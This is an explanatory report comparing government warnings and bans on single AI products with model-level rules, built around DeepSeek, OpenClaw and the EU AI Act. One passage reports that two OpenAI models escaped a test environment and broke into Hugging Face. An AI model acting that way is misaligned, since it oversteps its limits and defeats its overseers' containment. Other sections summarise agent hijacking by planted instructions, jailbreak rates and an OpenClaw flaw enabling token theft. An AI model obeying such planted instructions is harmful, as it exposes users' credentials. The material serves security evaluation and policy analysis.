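# Security warnings and bans on individual AI products as a fast tool of AI governance

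## What product-level security measures are

A product-level security measure is a government action against one named product or supplier: a public warning, a deadline for fixing a flaw, a suspension or a ban. Governments first took such measures against ordinary software. In 2017 the United States told its civilian agencies to remove the antivirus programs of Kaspersky, a Russian company, and in 2023 Australia restricted the video app TikTok on official devices. Measures against AI products go back at least to the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. In early 2025 Italy and Australia acted within five days of each other against the chatbot made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. By 2026 national cybersecurity bodies were also issuing warnings about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools, files and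 accounts to carry out tasks.

### The layers of an AI product

"DeepSeek" is the name of several things at once, and a ban on one of them may leave the others alone.

The bottom layer is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that turn a prompt into an answer. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that the company publishes the weights and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Thomas writes in *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* that an organisation can run DeepSeek's V4 models on its own servers without an account and without sending any data off-site, and that people routinely confuse this with using a Chinese company's hosted service.

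The host is whoever runs the model's weights and therefore receives what users type. When DeepSeek is the host, the text goes to China, where DeepSeek (2026) states in its February privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data. Other companies can also host DeepSeek's models. According to Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026), Microsoft was considering a version of DeepSeek V4 for its office agent Copilot Cowork in June and would run the model entirely on its own cloud, Azure, where customers' data would stay.

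Microsoft also forbids its own staff to use the DeepSeek app, while offering DeepSeek's earlier R1 model to Azure customers, as Digital Watch's *Microsoft bans DeepSeek app for staff use* recounts. This looks inconsistent until one separates the layers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave two reasons for the staff ban: data could end up on Chinese servers, and Chinese censorship and propaganda could colour the answers. A change of host deals with the first. It doesn't obviously deal with the second, since a slant that training put into the weights travels with them. (Microsoft told Axios that it had fine-tuned V4 partly to reduce bias, so it seems to take the point.)

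The layer above the host is the app, the program or website that the user sees. DeepSeek has its own app, and other developers build theirs on its platform. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover other developers' apps, and the company leaves it to each developer to tell users what happens to their data.

The last layer is the permissions that the user grants. A chat app on a phone may ask for access to the microphone or photo library, while an agent may hold passwords, read a mailbox and run programs. Both can run on the same model weights, but the damage an attacker could do differs greatly. Each user sets these permissions, so no supplier fully controls this layer.

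### Advisories and the teams that issue them

Governments have four main kinds of product-level measure. From weakest to strongest, they are advisories, binding deadlines for fixes, procurement or device bans, and market-wide suspensions.

A security advisory is a published notice that names a product, describes a weakness or threat and sets out what users should do. It usually comes from a computer emergency response team, or CERT. The first CERT opened at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread through the early internet. According to Communications of the ACM, the officials who proposed such a team wanted people on duty around the clock and a single point of coordination. Most countries now have at least one CERT. China's is CNCERT, and in the United States the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of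 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), publishes advisories. *Article 10, NIS 2 Directive* requires every EU member state to designate at least one such team, which EU law calls a CSIRT. EnCaViBS's *The Tasks of a CSIRT under NIS 1 and NIS 2* (2023) sets out these teams' legal tasks, which include monitoring threats, flaws and incidents across the country and sending early warnings to important organisations.

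An advisory normally binds nobody. A company that ignores one breaks no rule and keeps the flaw.

Most bulletins follow a set form. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026), dated 2 February, is an example. It concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Near the top, it lists the affected versions as OpenClaw "before 2026.1.29", with the product's two other names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, in brackets. Users with a later version can tell from this line that the warning does not apply to them.

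The identifier, CVE-2026-25253, appears next to it. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a numbering scheme that gives each publicly known flaw one label. An administrator can use that label to match the Belgian bulletin to the developer's notice, a scanning tool or a warning from another country.

The bulletin also gives a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It lists the inputs to the score as a string of abbreviations: the attack works over a network, is not complex, needs no prior access, needs some action by the user, and does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The formula turns these into 5.87 points for impact and 2.84 for ease of exploitation, adds them and rounds up to the next tenth. If the attack had needed no action by the user, the score would have been 9.8. Lowering the score by a full point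 because the user must click once is questionable for an agent. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium itself warns that an "automated fetch" of a malicious page could be enough, and an agent that browses unattended may in effect supply the click, so the score may well understate the danger.

According to the text below the score, an attacker who gets OpenClaw to load a malicious page can run code with whatever privileges the agent has and steal the keys and tokens stored on the machine. The centre had no evidence that anyone had yet done so. It recommends installing the update with the highest priority after testing, and watching more closely for intruders, since an update does not undo a break-in that has already happened.

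The line listing the affected versions is probably the most important part of a warning, and it is easy to get wrong. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), a bulletin from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, lists six CVE numbers with a single version line, "All versions prior to 2026.1.29". But the flaw database entry in vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25253* lists one of the six, CVE-2026-28446, as affecting all versions before 2026.2.1. If the database is right, a user running 2026.1.29 or a later version before 2026.2.1 would have read the bulletin and wrongly felt safe.

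### Binding deadlines

A security advisory gains legal force when an authority can order agencies to act on it by a deadline. The US federal government does this through binding operational directives, which U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* (2020) describes as "a compulsory direction to an agency" for protecting federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. By law, DHS develops these directives and oversees their implementation, and CISA, which is part of DHS, now issues them. They bind federal civilian agencies but don't apply to national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

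CISA's current directive on fixing flaws is *BOD 26-04*, dated 10 June 2026. It gives agencies 3, 14 or 60 days to act, depending on whether the public internet can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (CISA's public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used), whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain total rather than partial control. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* lists the most urgent cases, which seem to follow a simple rule that an agency has three days if at least three of these four conditions are true.

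AI software now appears in the catalog regularly. In August CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and gave agencies until 7 August to fix it, as Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (2026) reported. On 2 September it added a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to AI models, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) relayed the August listing, an order to American agencies, as advice to Thai readers a day before the American deadline.

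The directive was also only advice for most Americans. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," a CISA official told AFCEA, and CISA's announcement (2026) only recommends the approach to other organisations. The directive affects some suppliers indirectly. The law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that it does not apply to contractors, but agencies have to review their contracts with those who run systems for them. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, made its own matching rules mandatory by 7 December.

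Although the directive is binding, the consequences for an agency that misses the date are not entirely clear. SecurityWeek notes that the previous directive, from 2021, required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise late ones. The pressure to comply comes from reporting and oversight rather than fines.

### Bans on buying and using a product

A deadline for a fix does not work when a government objects to the supplier or to the country where the data goes, because no update will help. Governments usually respond by keeping the product out of the public sector. A procurement ban stops public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying or using a product. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets agencies exclude and remove technology that poses a supply chain risk. For AI apps, banning them from work devices is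 often more effective than restricting purchases, because an employee can install a free chatbot without buying anything.

Australia's measure against DeepSeek is of this kind. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, the department's head may issue directions that the heads of federal bodies must follow, and the direction of 4 February 2025 requires them to block DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on government systems and remove any they find. This direction does not apply to private citizens or companies.

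The state of Victoria followed with a version that distinguishes between the layers. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* covers everything that DeepSeek supplies, directly or indirectly, but exempts open-source language models that a public body runs locally on a government system, provided that the body takes suitable precautions and "the entire codebase is available for inspection". The last condition fits language models poorly, because weights are numbers that nobody can read the way they read code. Police and regulators may still use the app when their work requires it, on a separate device with no access to official information. A body that wants to depart from the guideline must give written reasons to the state's top civil servant, which is a mild sanction but records who made the decision.

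A binding operational directive can also ban a product. CISA's *BOD 17-01*, the 2017 Kaspersky order, gave agencies 30 days to find the company's products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin. It did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. A ban on an AI product could leave a similar gap, because one company's model may run under another company's brand.

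### Suspensions across a whole market

The strongest measure makes a product unavailable to everyone in a country, usually by placing legal obligations on the supplier. Italy's data protection authority used such a measure against DeepSeek after sending the company questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. Violating the order carries criminal penalties and administrative fines, and the companies had 60 days to appeal to a court. The grounds mostly concerned data protection, such as a privacy policy only in English and the lack of a representative in the EU, but the storage of data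 in China was also a security concern.

The 2024 American prohibition on Kaspersky went further than the 2017 directive and closed its gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition* barred the company from signing new US customers from 20 July 2024 and from supplying updates from 29 September. From 29 September, it also barred anyone from reselling Kaspersky software or building it into other products. Campus Technology's *Federal Ban of Kaspersky Sales Cites 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024) reported that sellers who continue face civil and criminal penalties. According to the Bureau, people who keep the program on their computers face no penalties, but their antivirus software no longer receives updates against new viruses, which is probably enough to persuade them to replace it.

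Governments also use this power for reasons other than security. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*).

### Rules for models

Model-level regulation, the alternative to all four, places general duties on those who develop or supply AI models, whatever product the model ends up in. A duty to test a model before release, for example, would apply to DeepSeek's weights whether DeepSeek, Microsoft or a ministry hosted them. Such rules are slow to take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Model-level rules also miss problems that product measures catch. The OpenClaw flaw was in the agent's own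 code, so a duty on model developers would not have covered it.

### What remains in question

It is hard to tell whether product-level measures change what people deploy. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its order, and registered users could still reach the service through the website that day. Judging the effect of the order itself therefore requires evidence about what users did afterwards.

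A second question is how measures spread between jurisdictions. The Queensland Government's *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* lists TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky, each beside the number of the matching federal direction. The list does not show whether Queensland examined each product and agreed, or relied on the federal government's judgment.

Some measures are false alarms, meaning that they target a product that does not pose the stated risk, or poses it no more than products the government leaves alone. Weak evidence, protectionism or politics can cause a false alarm. If other governments then copy the measure without checking it, many bans may rest on a single bad assessment.

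## Choosing between a product measure and a rule for models

People usually favor acting against a single product because it is fast, and favor rules for models because they also cover later products. Both reasons are roughly right, but the dates complicate the first and the laws' thresholds complicate the second.

| | Product-level measure | Model-level regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days if one official already has the power; over a year if several bodies must agree | About one to five years from bill to enforceable duty |
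| Reach | One product or supplier, often only on government devices | Every developer above a threshold, whatever the product |
| Evidence needed | Often just a judgment that the risk is unacceptable | A case for regulating the whole class, then proof that a developer broke a duty |
| Durability | Can last indefinitely, but a new product may escape it | Covers new products, but legislators can delay or weaken it |
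| Ease of reversal | The authority that issued it can usually lift it | A statute needs another statute |

### How long each takes

DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the company famous, on 20 January 2025. Italy issued an order against the company 10 days later, and Australia banned its products from government devices on 4 February, 15 days after the release. The United States was much slower. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order that removes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies is dated 24 July 2026, which is 550 days after R1's release. The public learned of it only on 19 October, 637 days after the release, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. DeepSeek had released another model a couple of days earlier, as Chen (2026) notes in *Homeland Security bans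 DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*.

The difference probably has a lot to do with who has to agree. Australia's direction needed only one official. DHS used the supply chain law FASCSA, under which a council of federal agencies reviews public and non-public information about a supplier and makes a recommendation. DHS, the Department of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence then each decide for their own part of government, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. The first order under this law, against the software company Acronis, took effect on 11 July 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Congress had passed the law six and a half years earlier, in December 2018.

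That history shows that the usual comparison is uneven, because people tend to time a product measure from the product's release to the order, but a model rule from the first bill to the first enforceable duty. Australia's 15 days leave out the time it took to set up a system of binding directions. If lawmaking time is counted for both, FASCSA took longer to produce its first order than the EU AI Act took to go from proposal to enforceable duties on models.

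| Model-level rule | Start | Became law | Duties apply from | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021 | 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in effect |
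| Three federal proposals | 2026 | – | – | None is law |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. Duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. That is 1,929 days after the proposal, or three and a half times the American delay over DeepSeek. (The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, so the figure is a little unfair to them.)

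The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But a request for information falls far short of a ban, and in late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

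California was much faster. Its legislature took up SB 53 in January 2025, the month of R1's release, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its duties on model developers were therefore in force 204 days before the date of DHS's order against a single supplier. The debate had started earlier, though, and the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 53 is also fairly light. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws rely mainly on civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation.

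The federal government has no comparable statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) lists three major proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, those parts would not have applied until June 2028.

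A president can act faster by executive order, but a successor can undo the order just as fast. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. A later president could also revoke Trump's own AI order of 2 June 2026.

### Who and what each one reaches

Most product measures reach few people. The American order does not cover private computers or personal use. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, says that agencies will find it hard to track other companies' products that contain DeepSeek's technology. A market-wide suspension like Italy's reaches more people but still applies to only one supplier.

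Model-level rules look much broader. However, they usually have a size threshold, and the threshold can exclude the very model that caused the alarm. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. R1 builds on an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, and DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters (the numbers in the model that do work on each piece of text) and 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in training. A standard estimate is six operations per active parameter per token:

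6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use about 29 times as much computing as V3's training to reach it, which is very unlikely. So SB 53 would almost certainly not have applied to R1 if it had been in force in January 2025.

The EU's threshold is far lower. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose from roughly 10²³ operations if it can generate text or certain other media, so R1 would qualify. The heavier duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes only above 10²⁵ operations. Below that level, a developer mostly has to document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Publishing the weights under an open licence removes part of the documentation duty.

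None of these duties covers which country a chatbot company stores its users' prompts in, which was a large part of what worried Australia and Italy. For that risk, the alternative to a product ban is a general rule on data rather than a law on models.

### Evidence, durability and reversal

Much like any employer, a government can decide what its own staff install, so it needs little proof. Australia's direction rested on a finding that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable risk to the Australian Government's technology estate", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Australia Bans China's DeepSeek On Government Devices*. The department did not need to show that DeepSeek had broken a law or that anyone had lost data. Officials can therefore act before harm occurs, but false alarms are also more likely.

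For a model-level rule, legislators need reason to think that a whole class of models is risky, and a regulator later has to establish that a particular developer broke a duty. The second task takes expertise that regulators are short of. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers were about to begin. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that criticises the most demanding duties for resting on developers' own declarations and calls for the capacity to check them.

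Neither tool is clearly more durable. The Acronis order has no end date, but a ban on a named product can become outdated as the supplier changes what it sells. A general rule handles new products better, but legislators can postpone it before it takes effect. An EU amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EU published this postponement on 24 July 2026, the same date that appears on the American DeepSeek order.

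Product measures are easier to reverse, at least formally. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in mid-February 2025, and the service was available again about ten weeks later, at the end of April, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). Amending the EU's AI Act took 250 days, from the Commission's proposal of the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026, by the dates in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

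Officials might not use that freedom. South Korea's privacy regulator had specific complaints that DeepSeek could fix, but a supplier banned for being Chinese cannot remove the reason for the ban. An official who lifts such a ban also takes the blame if something later goes wrong, so indefinite bans on government devices may long outlast the evidence for them.

### What each tool misses

A measure against one product does not fix the same weakness in others. The Belgian warning about OpenClaw helped only OpenClaw's users. Another agent with the same flaw in its code would need its own warning, and somebody would first have to find the flaw there.

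Drafters sometimes write a product ban to cover future products too. The American ban on DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems also covers "any successor application or service", according to ETO, a Georgetown University project that catalogues AI laws. This wording should cover a renamed DeepSeek app, but it would not cover another company's chatbot that sends the same kind of data to the same country. To include that chatbot, the drafters would have to describe the risk without naming the supplier, which would make the ban a general rule, though a narrow one.

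Product measures also fail when the danger arises before there is a product. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Banning ChatGPT from government laptops would have done nothing about the break-in. A rule for models that requires containment and the reporting of serious incidents at least covers this kind of event, although the Commission could not yet enforce its version in July.

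Model-level rules also have a gap, because they do not cover badly configured installations. Suppose a small company runs an agent on a model whose developer has met every duty in the AI Act and SB 53. The company has given the agent administrator rights, left its control panel open to the internet and ignored the last few updates. The developer cannot correct any of this, and if the company downloaded the weights, the developer may not know that the installation exists. A model that resists malicious instructions might limit the damage, but the company's administrator is the one who can fix the installation, and security advisories are written for administrators.

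The choice depends a good deal on where the fault lies. If it is in the model's weights, every product that uses them may share it, so a rule for the developer makes sense. If it is in the app, the host or the permissions, a product measure is usually better. A government that expects such a fault in many products also needs a general rule for products.

### Withdrawing a product under the AI Act

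The AI Act combines the two approaches. It sets general duties, which an authority can enforce by taking one product off the market. The Act treats a finished product, which it calls an AI system, separately from the model inside it.

The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out the procedure for national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether it complies with the AI Act. If it does not, the authority gives the operator at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator does not act in time, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. The restriction or ban counts as justified if nobody objects within three months, or within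 30 days for breaches of the Act's outright prohibitions.

Fifteen working days is three weeks, close to Australia's 15 days. But the evaluation beforehand has no such limit, and the authority must find an actual breach. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later, so for now many products have few rules to breach other than the prohibitions and the transparency rules.

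Authorities have two further powers over high-risk systems. They can order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified, according to the European Commission's *Article 82* page. This is the closest the Act comes to the judgment behind a security ban, but a general chatbot is often not a high-risk system. The second power is more bureaucratic. Authorities can eventually withdraw a system over persistent failings such as missing technical documents, according to the European Commission's *Article 83* page.

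The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office sole power to enforce the Act, with some exceptions, when the same company develops both the model and the system built on it, according to the European Commission's *Article 75* page. DeepSeek's chatbot and ChatGPT both fit that description. A national authority that suspects a breach must send a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only 8 of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*.

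Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, took only two days to act against DeepSeek. It could still act that quickly, because the AI Act leaves data protection law in place. Data protection law may well remain the quicker route in urgent cases.

The Commission can also act against a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's commitments binding. A provider that refuses a request can be fined, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

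This power is limited for open-weight models. DeepSeek could stop offering its weights in the EU, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

The Act can also ban a whole class of product. In December 2026 it began prohibiting AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban took effect about eleven months after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over such images, but it applies to every supplier, including those that have not yet launched a product.

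### Whether product bans displace general rules

Supporters of quick action argue that once a civil servant has pasted a confidential document into a chatbot, no later law can undo the disclosure. The EU's enforcement powers of August 2026 could not prevent such disclosures in February 2025. A mistaken ban on government devices, on the other hand, does fairly little harm if staff have other chatbots. Some politicians wanted to go much further. Within weeks of R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that, as Silicon UK describes it, would threaten Americans who used DeepSeek with prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The argument that a mistaken ban does little harm does not apply to penalties this severe.

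Bans could instead use up the political attention that general rules need. A ban on a foreign chatbot is popular, and few domestic companies object to it. It lets ministers show they have acted on AI without changing any other product.

Australia's record fits this worry. The government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, and published a National AI Plan in December 2025 that relied on existing laws instead of the guardrails. But this sequence does not show that the ban caused the change of policy, and the government faced other pressures against new regulation, including concern about productivity.

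In New York, by contrast, Governor Kathy Hochul banned DeepSeek from state government devices in February 2025 and signed the RAISE Act that December. A product ban therefore does not always displace a rule for models, but two cases are too few to show how often it does.

The two camps also agree more than their debate suggests. The open letter to EU leaders calls for full enforcement of the general rules, with removal from the market among the final steps. Its signatories want the power to pull a product, as long as it can be used against any developer that breaks the rules.

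## Establishing that a product poses the risk

Whichever tool a government picks, somebody first has to show that the product poses the risk. A checkable claim names the version tested, what happened in the test and which layer is at fault, such as the app, the servers or the weights. "DeepSeek is unsafe" names none of these, so it is too vague to check. DeepSeek is still a useful case because researchers have published tests of all three layers.

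### DeepSeek's app and servers

NowSecure (2025), which sells security testing for mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iOS app on real devices and published the results on 6 February. DeepSeek had switched off App Transport Security, an Apple safeguard that stops apps from sending sensitive data unencrypted. The app sent some registration and device data without encryption, so anyone in control of the network could read or change it. The app also encrypted a user ID with 3DES, an outdated method, using a key that the developers had written into the app. It also stored usernames and passwords insecurely, although an attacker would generally need physical access to the unlocked phone to get them.

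NowSecure's test does not show that an eavesdropper could read people's chats, although the company lists users' prompts among the data at risk. The unencrypted requests in its write-up contain details such as the phone's language and operating system, and its list of network addresses shows that the chat itself used an encrypted connection.

The company also found the app sending device data to Volcengine, a cloud platform that belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. One Volcengine address led to a server in the United States on an American telecom company's network, so a server's location doesn't show who can read the data sent to it.

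This evidence concerns only the app layer, and only the iOS version, since NowSecure had not analysed the Android app. The University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) reports that the Canadian university's IT department confirmed the missing encryption for itself a week later, so that part of the evidence is fairly solid.

In late January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz mapped about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, including chats and secret keys in plain text. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. This fault in DeepSeek's hosting could have let outsiders read users' chats, but Wiz did not report that anyone had. After the repair, the discovery was mostly evidence of how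 carelessly DeepSeek had been running its servers.

The weakest of the well-known findings came from Feroot, a Canadian web security company. *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek's Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom* (Tsarynny, 2025) describes code on DeepSeek's website that could send login information to China Mobile, which the United States has barred from its telecom market. *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025) reports that the Associated Press asked two academics to check, and both confirmed that the login page contained links to China Mobile's systems. Neither Feroot nor the academics saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, and none of them analysed the mobile app.

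The code may have an innocent explanation. Many mobile operators offer a service that lets customers log in without a password by confirming their phone number over the operator's network. Code for China Mobile's version could be on every user's login page but run only for China Mobile's customers. This would explain both the code's presence and the absence of traffic in North America, but it is a guess. One of the academics, Joel Reardon, thought the code probably did send data for some users or some login methods.

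Feroot's claim appeared on 5 February and NowSecure's report a day later. Italy and Australia had already acted by then, so neither government could have relied on the published versions. They could have used Wiz's discovery, unpublished evidence, or DeepSeek's own privacy policy.

DeepSeek's privacy policy supports an argument that requires no technical testing. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, reasons in *DeepSeek* that China's intelligence laws give the authorities access to data held by companies based there, and that DeepSeek stores prompts and account details in China. The company confirms that it stores this data there. The argument shows that the authorities could obtain the data, but an official still has to judge how likely they are to want a particular user's prompts, which probably differs between a foreign ministry and a parks department.

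### DeepSeek's weights

The main evidence on DeepSeek's weights comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so DeepSeek's app and servers played no part in the results.

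One set of tests concerned agent hijacking. In these tests, as CAISI defines them, an agent working on a legitimate task encounters data that contains an attacker's instructions. For example, an agent summarising a mailbox might read an email containing instructions to forward the user's passwords. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American frontier models that CAISI tested. In one scenario, Ticong reports, a DeepSeek agent tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. All the tests took place in a simulated environment.

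Another set concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8%.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to Ticong, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. For a ministry that works in English, the relevant ratio is therefore closer to two than to four.

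Censorship is harder to assign to a layer, because DeepSeek seems to have applied it in two places. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) cites the analyst Kevin Xu's observation that the original V3 would discuss the Tiananmen massacre when people ran it on their own computers, so at least some of that model's censorship came from DeepSeek's cloud service. R1 censors even when run locally. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1, and V3 censored 1,344 of them, or about 13%. The prompts were chosen for their effect on R1, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between the two models. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on nearly all of the 99 most heavily censored topics in its dataset, R1's visible reasoning contained far more of the sensitive keywords than its final answers did.

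Such results go out of date quickly. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites test data in which DeepSeek's next update of V3 was more evasive than the original. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These percentages are not comparable with those for V3.1 because CAISI had enlarged its question set by then.

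CAISI had reported in September that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The 2026 evaluation covered capability and cost, not security.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers an open-weight model from Z.ai, a company based in Beijing. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. An official who wanted to exclude Chinese models because attackers can easily hijack them would have to explain why GLM-5.2 should be excluded too.

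By the date of the US order against DeepSeek, CAISI's September evaluation was almost ten months old, and DeepSeek had moved on to V4.

### What disappears when someone else runs the weights

In early 2025 India announced a plan to run DeepSeek's model on national servers, as China Media Project reported. NowSecure recommended the same approach to companies that wanted the model without the app, and warned that the built-in censorship would remain unless someone customised the model.

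| Finding | Layer | When another host runs the weights in its own app |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted device data and weak keys (NowSecure) | iOS app | Disappears |
| Open database (Wiz) | Host | Disappears, but the new host needs its own check |
| Links to China Mobile (Feroot) | Web login page | Disappears |
| Storage in China | Host | Disappears if the new host stores data elsewhere |
| Censorship by DeepSeek's cloud service | Host | Disappears |
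| Censorship and state narratives in the model | Weights | Remains unless someone retrains the model |
| Weakness against hijacking (CAISI) | Weights | Remains, but filters and tighter permissions can limit the damage |
| Weakness against jailbreaks (CAISI) | Weights | Remains, but the host can add filters |

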